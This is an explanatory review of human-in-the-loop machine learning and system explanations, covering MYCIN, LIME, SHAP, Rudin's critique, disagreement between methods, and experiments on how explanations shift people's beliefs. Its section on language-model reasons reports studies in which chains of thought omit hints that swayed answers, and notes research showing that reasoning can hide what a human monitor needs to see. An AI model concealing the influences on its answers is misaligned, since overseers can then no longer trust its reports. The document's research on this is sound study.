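# Human-in-the-loop machine learning and the role of system explanations

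## Where people enter the loop and what systems explain

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people supply judgments while a model is being trained, while it is in use, or both. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. For example, developers might start with many X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of those diagnoses, and the model then produces diagnoses for new X-rays. People diagnose the examples, decide what to do with the outputs, and sometimes send corrections back.

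A system explanation is information that a system gives about why it produced an output or how it works in general. People need explanations because a doctor, for example, can't read a reason from a model's millions of internal numbers. Research on explanations and research on human involvement developed mostly separately. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes one field that explained systems to people but left them as passive observers, and another that collected human feedback but mostly ignored explanations.

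### Two loops

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its radiologists can influence what happens in two quite different ways.

In the training loop, human answers change the model. For example, radiologists label thousands of images as showing pneumonia or not, and engineers train the model on those labels. Every few months, the radiologists review and correct the model's mistakes, and the engineers retrain it. Each label or correction slightly affects the model's output for every later patient.

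In the decision loop, a radiologist opens one patient's X-ray, sees a flag with "pneumonia, 87%" beside it, and accepts or overrides the flag. Her choice changes the patient's report, but it doesn't change the model unless someone has arranged for overrides to be added to the training data. Otherwise, she could correct the same mistake in forty reports and the model would keep making it. Most human oversight, meaning the assignment of people to detect and prevent harm from a system's operation, also happens in this loop.

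The arrangement can also reinforce the model's errors. If radiologists approve incorrect flags and the hospital then trains the model on the signed reports, the training data will include those mistakes as correct answers.

The explanation people need also depends on which loop they are in. A radiologist helping to train the model needs to see what to fix and can spend an afternoon on it, while one with a patient waiting needs to know whether to believe a particular output, probably within a minute.

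### Who controls the learning

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) classifies the ways people take part in training by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control. It selects the X-rays to be labeled, typically those on which its output is least certain, and requests a label for each. In interactive machine learning, the user and the system work more closely together, in short cycles where the user sees what the model does and changes it through feedback. In machine teaching, control belongs to domain experts, who know the subject matter but do not build models. A radiologist, for example, would decide which cases the model trains on and when it has trained on enough of them.

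A "short" cycle involves small, focused changes as well as speed. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes the updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount, so that users can connect their actions with the results. The paper contrasts this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small, and the specialists would adjust the settings before the next meeting. The specialists found this process so laborious that they built algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

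A strong argument for active learning is that it reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels. But it treats the person as an "oracle", a source that returns a correct label for every query. Amershi and colleagues object that "users are people, not oracles". Constant questions annoy people, and those who only answer questions lose track of what they have taught, so their mental model (their beliefs about how the system works) gets worse as training goes on. People also want to contribute more than labels, for example by pointing out an input that the system ignores or weighs too heavily. A radiologist who can only enter "no pneumonia" cannot add that the model seems to be reacting to a chest drain.

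The objection has limits. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that active learning has worked well where developers pay people to label over long periods, and a hospital could hire such people. The objection matters when the person in the loop also has to live with the model. Teso and colleagues add that the person teaching an active learner can't see what it has learned or how her answers affected it. Explanations are one way to show her, and in explanatory interactive learning the user corrects the model's explanations as well as its labels.

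### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one case, such as why a model classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as which patterns generally push its output toward pneumonia. The two can differ without either being wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters a great deal across all cases may not matter in a particular one, and vice versa.

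Explanations also differ in their vocabulary. Teso and colleagues distinguish four kinds and illustrate them with a loan application.

- A feature attribution, which they call an input attribution, gives each input a number for its share in one prediction: so much for salary, so much for age, so much for the applicant's job. On an X-ray the inputs are pixels, and the numbers become a heat map over the image.
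- An example attribution points to training cases that support the output, such as a handful of earlier X-rays with the same diagnosis.
- A rule joins conditions to a conclusion. A lender's rule might refuse anyone with a low salary and no steady job.
- A concept attribution works like a feature attribution but uses ideas that a person would use. "Fluid at the base of the left lung" is a concept, and pixel 40,212 is not.

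Teso and colleagues classify rules as global explanations and the rest as local. The distinction isn't strict, since Ribeiro and colleagues give an overview of a whole model by picking a few representative cases and explaining each one.

Stated confidence, like the 87% beside the pneumonia flag, does not fit any of the four because, strictly speaking, it contains no reason. It belongs here because people use it for the same purpose, to decide how closely to look at the image before they sign.

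A language model, which is trained to produce text, might write that an opacity in the lower right lobe suggests pneumonia. The explanation reads like a note from a colleague, and the radiologist can conveniently ask a follow-up question. But the sentence about the opacity is itself a model's output, and it can appear whether or not the opacity influenced the diagnosis. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not people find it convincing, so fluent writing is not evidence of faithfulness.

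### "Why" in expert systems

Computer explanations began with expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from handwritten if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on identifying infections and choosing drugs for them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the code of the rule the program was currently trying. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

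*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a physician for one more fact, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, including that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and then prints the rule. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The .8 is an early form of stated confidence. A second WHY displays the higher-level rule that uses the category to find the organism's identity. The HOW command displays the evidence for a fact. When the physician applies it to the gram stain, the program prints that she supplied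 the result in answer to question 11.

These explanations had an advantage over later ones because they showed the rules that the program ran, but they were also narrow. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program answered WHY with the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served. It could not justify the rule because nobody had entered the medical justification. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert judged edited traces of this kind helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. Gilbert also described efforts to embed explanations in a dialogue where the user could steer the topic, something language models have made easy.

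*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* complains that, in the period since MYCIN, explanations became common in systems well before anyone had accounted for why users needed them. *Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) brought the studies together and argued that people need explanations when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, or when they lack a specific piece of knowledge needed to help solve the problem. People will not use explanations that take too much effort to get, so a system should provide them automatically where it can do so unobtrusively, and should fit them to the case at hand.

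Gregor and Benbasat also drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. They expected explanations with adequate justification to be more persuasive. In Toulmin's terms, MYCIN could print its data and warrants but contained no backing for the warrants.

### LIME

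A neural network has no if-then rules to display, so an explanation method has to construct a simpler substitute. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) names LIME and SHAP as the two most popular feature-based methods and connects both to the "why and why not" explanations that Gregor and Benbasat discussed for expert systems.

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works by sending inputs to the model and reading the outputs, without access to the model's insides. For the pneumonia X-ray, the software first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a small linear model, which is a weighted sum, to predict the output from which patches were present. Copies closer to the original count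 more in the fit, and a cap on the number of patches keeps the result readable. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. The same method works for text, with words deleted instead of patches greyed out.

Ribeiro and colleagues' method assumes that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may be nearly linear around a single case. They acknowledge that no linear summary will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They also acknowledge that patches of an image cannot express some reasons. For example, a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which is not in any one patch. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in the explanation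 itself.

### SHAP and the price of a balcony

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Feature *i* receives

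$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's prediction when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is what *i* adds when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So the formula lets the features arrive in every possible order, records what *i* adds each time, and takes the average.

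Take a model that predicts rents. For a flat with no balcony and no central location it predicts 1,000. A balcony alone brings the prediction to 1,100, a central location alone to 1,300, and both together to 1,600. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Balcony adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|
| Balcony, then location | 100 | 500 |
| Location, then balcony | 300 | 300 |
| Average | 200 | 400 |

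The balcony receives 200 and the location 400. Together they make up the 600 that separates this flat from the baseline.

Removing the balcony from this flat lowers the predicted price by 300, while adding one to a flat outside the centre raises it by 100. The balcony's SHAP value of 200 matches neither change, because a balcony and a central location together add an extra 200, which the formula splits equally between them. This makes the value easy to misread. Bauer and colleagues explain a SHAP value of +500 for a balcony as meaning that the balcony raises the apartment's predicted price by $500, and most people would read it that way.

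Lundberg and Lee defend the formula by three properties it guarantees. The attributions add up exactly to the prediction, which they call local accuracy. An absent feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. Only one set of numbers of this additive form has all three properties, and LIME's usual weights do not produce it. In the rent model, if LIME tries all four combinations and halves a sample's weight for each feature removed, the best-fitting sum starts from about 911 and gives the balcony 233 and the location 433. The total is about 1,578, some 22 short of the actual prediction. LIME gives more weight to samples close to this flat, where both features are worth more. That choice is defensible, but a user who saw only one of the two charts would not know which kind of attribution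 it showed.

In practice, software estimates the values from a sample, because the number of groups doubles with every feature and twenty features already require over a million predictions. In SHAP, the baseline is the model's average prediction, and an "absent" feature is one whose value is unknown. Since most models cannot run with a missing input, the software fills the gap with values from other cases, often assuming that features vary independently. The average may then include combinations of features never found in a rented flat.

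### What an explanation might help a person do

An explanation might help someone interpret an output, challenge it, or learn from it. Gregor and Benbasat thought people need explanations in corresponding circumstances: when they lack a piece of knowledge, see an apparent anomaly, or want to learn. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by the MYCIN team, lists the similar purposes of understanding, debugging and education, and adds acceptance and persuasion. These last two mainly serve whoever wants the system used, since persuading a radiologist to accept the system's flag helps her patient only if the flag is right.

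Interpreting an output means understanding it well enough to use it. A radiologist, for example, wants to know which part of which lung the system flagged before she writes her report. An explanation for this purpose needs to be little more than readable and faithful to the model.

People challenge a model by finding grounds to reject its output or change the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the real task. It is very hard to spot from the predictions alone, but easy to spot in an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons. Challenging a model also requires knowledge that did not come from the model, in this case that ID numbers do not cause disease.

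Learning means coming away with better beliefs about the system or the part of the world it predicts. Learning about the world requires the most from an explanation, because the explanation must match the model and the model must also be right. A landlord who studies the rent chart learns how balconies affect the model's predictions, but the chart doesn't show whether tenants would pay for one.

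## Whether an explanation reports how the model reached its output

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds reasonable to the reader, without being faithful to how the model reached its output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg. A radiologist can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but to judge faithfulness she would have to compare the explanation with the model's internal workings.

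### Four explanations of one X-ray

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes researchers noticing that their neural network was responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word identified the equipment, and hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can predict disease even though it is not a medical sign of it.

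Suppose a pneumonia model flags an X-ray that has a cloudy patch in the left lung and the word "portable" in one corner. The radiologist sees a heat map alongside the flag.

| What the model relied on | What the heat map highlights | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloudy patch | The cloudy patch | Yes | Yes |
| The word "portable" | The word "portable" | Yes | No |
| The word "portable" | The cloudy patch | No | Yes |
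| The cloudy patch | The collarbone | No | No |

A map is most dangerous when it highlights the patch of lung but the model relied on the word printed on the X-ray. The radiologist sees the spot she would have chosen highlighted, and she signs the report. She may be right about this patient. But she now believes that the model bases its output on the lungs, and she will trust it with a later patient whose pneumonia it misses because the X-ray came from a fixed machine and lacks the word. A map that highlighted the word would have looked absurd, but it would have been much more useful because the engineers would have gone back to their training data.

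### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks that people should stop relying on explanations of this kind for high-stakes decisions. By a "black box" she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or one whose owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is one whose form people have restricted so that they can follow it, such as a short list of rules. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

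1. A separate explanation of a black box must sometimes differ from the black box.
2. A user cannot tell when it does.
3. An interpretable model can usually do the same job about as accurately.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Rudin argues that an explanation must differ from the model it explains, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This is right for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but less convincing for a narrower one. For example, "This flag disappears if you cover the word 'portable'" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

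Rudin answers that an incomplete explanation may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not why it labeled the photograph as a dog.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without computing them the same way. COMPAS is a proprietary score used in American courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate it, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) suggests that this kind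 of mismatch is common. Across 20 datasets, pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their three most important features in 76.8% of cases.

Rudin notes that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. That conclusion seems too strong. Doctors can work with tests that have similar error rates because they know the rates and can order a second test. But usually nobody has measured the error rate of an explanation. Agreement on outputs is also the wrong thing to measure, as the COMPAS dispute shows.

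But some users can run a second test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, recommend querying the model many times to answer a specific question about it. An engineer who suspects the model relies on the word "portable" can blank it out on a few hundred X-rays and count how many flags change. This takes time and access to the model, which a radiologist with a patient waiting doesn't have. So Rudin's premise is much more persuasive for people using a model's outputs than for people training it.

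**Are interpretable models accurate enough?** Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three if-then rules that a learning algorithm found. The rules use only age, sex and prior offences, and had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can read the rules and object to them, including one that predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance and being able to interpret the results helped the team correct its data.

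Both examples use tables with meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she maintains that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She also accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them.

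Her policy proposal allows for this. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would ban a black box only "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The rule is sensible for scores like COMPAS. If a black-box pneumonia model had no equally accurate interpretable alternative, the hospital could still use it and would still have to decide how much to trust its explanations.

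### Can an approximate explanation still expose a shortcut?

A defender of explanations might say that an imperfect explanation can still expose a shortcut, such as the patient ID numbers that predicted a diagnosis. Teso and colleagues make the same argument about watermarks in images, and Rudin concedes that "even an explainable model" would have revealed the "portable" problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues show why this can't be relied on in general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is their name for SHAP's guarantee that the attributions add up. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the actual one.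 For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only these attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing about whether the output responds to small changes in a feature.

Completeness can make a SHAP value misleading. If a model predicts rent from floor area alone, and its prediction for one flat equals its average prediction of 1,000, the SHAP value of floor area must be zero, because there is no difference from the average to divide up. But the model might predict 1,150 for a flat ten square metres larger, so a user would be wrong to conclude from the zero that floor area doesn't matter for this flat.

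The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee across all models in a class, so attributions may still work well on particular models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. LIME falls outside the theorem because its attributions need not add up in this way, but it can still mislead when the question is about the model's behaviour outside the neighbourhood LIME sampled.

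I would therefore treat the two possible results very differently.

A heat map that highlights the word "portable" suggests that the model uses it, which engineers can confirm by blanking out the word. The model may still use the word even if the heat map doesn't highlight it.

### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always tried several explanation methods at once, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They objected when methods listed different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

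Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of about 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages a model's sensitivity over noisy copies of the input, showed almost no correlation (0.001) in how they ranked individual pixels.

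The team also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The most common reasons were:

- one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%)
- one explanation matched the participant's intuition better (32%)
- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%)

Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

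Choosing explanations by intuition is a particular problem because it favors plausible ones. A team that chose this way for the "portable" X-ray would keep the map that highlighted the lung and discard the one that revealed the shortcut.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the method compares the prediction with. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct. In the earlier rent example, LIME's 233 and SHAP's 200 for the balcony measure slightly different things. They want researchers to report these assumptions with every attribution. Reporting them would help a practitioner who knows what she wants to measure, but it wouldn't tell her whether the result suits her decision.

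Other researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but cautions that explanation methods can agree and all be wrong.

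### Reasons written by language models

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One way to test whether this reasoning reports how the model reached its answer is to add something to the question that could change the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to an answer, such as a suggestion from the user. Young then counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in cases where it had changed the answer.

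Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. They also depended on the hint, and models acknowledged the user's suggestions 53.9% of the time. In a keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers may also omit acknowledgments because they are shorter. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, since three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

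Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests stop working as models become harder to sway with hints. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. In their experiment, a model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

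$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the predictor's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

This is evidence that the explanations carry information, but much of that information may not come from special access to the model's workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the Claude 4.5 family fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the drops for other families were similarly small. The predictors were themselves language models, so the results don't show how much people would gain.

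Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle sounds reasonable, but a reader who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would stay on course again.

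*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested stated reasons more directly on small open models. The models answered quiz questions by choosing among short profiles, then named something missing from a profile they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of three models, this shifted the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The result did not clearly replicate in three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. The stated reason sometimes mattered, but the evidence is mixed.

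It is also unclear whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits to an input that would change their own answers. The edits' success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that results improved steadily with size in one model family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models, and Young found that training method and model family mattered more than size. These studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. For example, an edit can change an answer without identifying what produced the original one.

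*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that existing tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice.

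Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Young reviews earlier research that found models can produce reasoning that hides what a human monitor would need to see.

### What a person may infer from an untested explanation

A radiologist can use an untested explanation as a suggestion about where to look. If the heat map highlights the base of the left lung and she finds an opacity there, her diagnosis is based on the opacity, and it would be just as sound if the map had highlighted that area by chance. She can also check a written explanation against the patient's record, which requires no knowledge of the model and would have caught the false complaints in Rastogi's experiment.

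When an explanation highlights part of a medical image, a clinician can't infer that the model used that area, that it ignored everything else, or that it will treat the next patient the same way. If the explanation looks odd, the model may have used a shortcut, or the explanation method may have misrepresented how the model reached a sound prediction. In either case, she has good reason to tell the engineers, who can change the highlighted area and run the model again.

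## How explanations change what people believe

People draw conclusions from the explanations they see at work, whether or not anyone has checked that the explanations are faithful. These conclusions become part of their mental models, which include beliefs about both the system and the part of the world it predicts. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes mental models as partial, evolving and sometimes inaccurate. An estate agent uses a mental model when she estimates what an apartment would sell for if it had a balcony.

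Suppose a pricing model attributes €5,000 of an apartment's predicted price to its balcony. A real estate agent may conclude that the model gives balconies a lot of weight, which is a belief about the system. She may conclude that buyers pay extra for balconies, which is a belief about the world. Or she may conclude that she has been underpricing balconies for years, which is a belief about her own ability. She can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For instance, if she thinks the model is wrong about balconies, the explanation changes what she believes about the model but not what she believes about buyers.

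*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that someone may trust a system more after seeing an explanation and still not understand how it works. Understanding is hard to measure. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a study in which 120 people judged why a car had behaved as it did. One explanation stated that the car had detected a stopped vehicle ahead. Asking people whether the car stopped for that reason would only have shown that they could repeat the explanation, so the researchers instead measured whether people came to disagree with a mistaken belief.

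People can respond to new information in two ways. In mental-model maintenance, a person fits the information to her existing beliefs, which stay the same or get stronger. In mental-model building, she restructures her beliefs because the information doesn't fit. For example, an agent who thinks balconies add €4,000 can easily accept a figure of €5,000, but one who thinks they add nothing has to revise some of her beliefs about the market. Bauer and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier information-systems research, note that maintenance takes less effort and causes less distress.

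### Choosing whom to trust with money

Bauer and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether explanations change beliefs about the world. In the first, 607 laypeople played an investment game online. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or invest them with a borrower. If she invests, she ends up with 20 if the borrower repays her and nothing if the borrower keeps everything. Investing therefore earns more on average than keeping the money if the chance of repayment is above one half. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study, and investors saw ten of their traits, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

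Each participant made ten decisions alone, then twenty with a model's help, then the original ten again, alone and in a different order. In the middle stage, one group saw only the model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, while the other also saw a LIME bar for each trait. Nobody received feedback between decisions.

The researchers estimated how much weight *w* people gave to a trait from how strongly it predicted their choice to invest. They then compared the change in weight between the two groups:

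$$\text{effect of explanations} = \bigl(w^{\text{explained}}_{\text{later}} - w^{\text{explained}}_{\text{first}}\bigr) - \bigl(w^{\text{unexplained}}_{\text{later}} - w^{\text{unexplained}}_{\text{first}}\bigr)$$

Subtracting the second group's change removes whatever came from practice or from the predictions themselves.

The LIME bars showed that competitiveness strongly lowered the predicted chance of repayment, patience strongly raised it, and agreeableness, the trait people had relied on most, hardly mattered. While visible, the bars increased the weight people gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by about 95%, and reduced the weight they gave to agreeableness by about 45%. They also reduced the weight people gave to the overall prediction by about 27%, although both groups expected the prediction to be about equally accurate.

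Only some of these changes lasted once people no longer had the system's help. Competitiveness still had about 149% more weight and patience about 59% more, but agreeableness returned to roughly its starting weight. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on any trait. People already tended to think that competitive borrowers were risky and patient ones were safe, so they kept the changes that fit their beliefs and dropped the change to agreeableness, which didn't fit. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to process information in a way that protects existing beliefs. But the evidence for it in this experiment comes mostly from the one trait where the explanations contradicted people's beliefs, and the researchers had to infer those beliefs from investments.

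The lessons also made people worse at the game. Accuracy here is the share of decisions that earned the investor the most money:

| Group | Before help | With help | After help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions with explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The model alone was correct about 69% of the time. Bauer and colleagues traced most of the damage to the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. Yet 77.4% of these borrowers repaid, close to the 79.8% of the others who did. The model's prediction of repayment already included a penalty for competitiveness, so investors who refused because of the long negative bar in the explanation were counting that penalty twice.

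### Pricing apartments

Laypeople might be easy to sway because they have no settled views about strangers' honesty. For the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people from the German real-estate industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, and asked them about their beliefs directly. The participants estimated prices per square metre for apartments that differed in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party.

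The experts first set a slider for each of these features to show how many euros they thought it added or subtracted. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. Afterwards they set the sliders again without help. Experts who had seen SHAP values moved their sliders by an average of €299. The others moved theirs by about €166 whether or not they had seen predictions, so predictions alone had no measurable effect on how they valued individual features.

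To measure where the beliefs moved, the researchers used a simple model of learning:

$$\text{new belief} = a \times \text{old belief} + (1-a) \times \text{explanation}$$

If *a* is 1, the expert ignores the explanation, and if it is 0, she adopts it completely. The researchers estimated the two weights separately, so they need not add up to one. In the version that adjusts for differences between experts and apartments, explanations lowered the weight on the old belief from 0.78 to 0.54 and raised the weight on the SHAP value from about 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.28. So experienced professionals moved roughly a quarter of the way towards the model's SHAP values after eight apartments.

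How far they moved depended on whether they already agreed. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the expert and the SHAP value both had balconies raising the price. Their estimates imply these weights on the explanation:

| Confidence in the old belief | Explanation conflicts | Explanation confirms |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
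| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference between the columns is large for beliefs held with high confidence but not statistically significant for beliefs held with low confidence. The right-hand column hardly changes between the last two rows, which suggests that confident experts mostly discounted explanations they disliked rather than giving extra weight to ones they liked.

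Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, under Bayes' rule, people should not weight an explanation by whether it agrees with them. That holds if they know how reliable the explanation is, but nobody showed these experts how well the model had performed. Someone who has sold apartments for fourteen years can reasonably conclude that a stranger who insists balconies make apartments cheaper is unreliable. The experiment can't distinguish this doubt from a wish to be right, but in either case the experts learned least where they and the model disagreed most.

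There is also some evidence that people are not especially drawn to explanations they agree with. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave people two explanations of a news item, which sometimes conflicted, so they could have picked the one they liked. People tended to keep their first decisions with every kind of explanation, and the study found no strong evidence that conflicting explanations made them more likely to do so.

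**Spillover.** At the end, each of Bauer and colleagues' experts priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern German city whose housing market differs greatly from those of Frankfurt and Cologne. The model had no data from Chemnitz, and nobody had any help. The pattern that the experts had learned does not exist there, so the lesson should have stayed behind in the western cities, but it didn't:

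| Average estimate per square metre | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions with explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown a high Green vote adding about €652 to the predicted price and a low one subtracting about €613. Experts who had seen these values applied the same pattern when estimating prices in Chemnitz, where they had no tool, and those whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most accounted for the effect. Their average estimates for districts with many and few Green voters differed by almost €3,000, more than twice the difference in the explanations. The size of this gap should be treated with caution, because each expert gave only one estimate and the difference for districts with many Green voters is only marginally significant. The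 estimates were also no less accurate overall.

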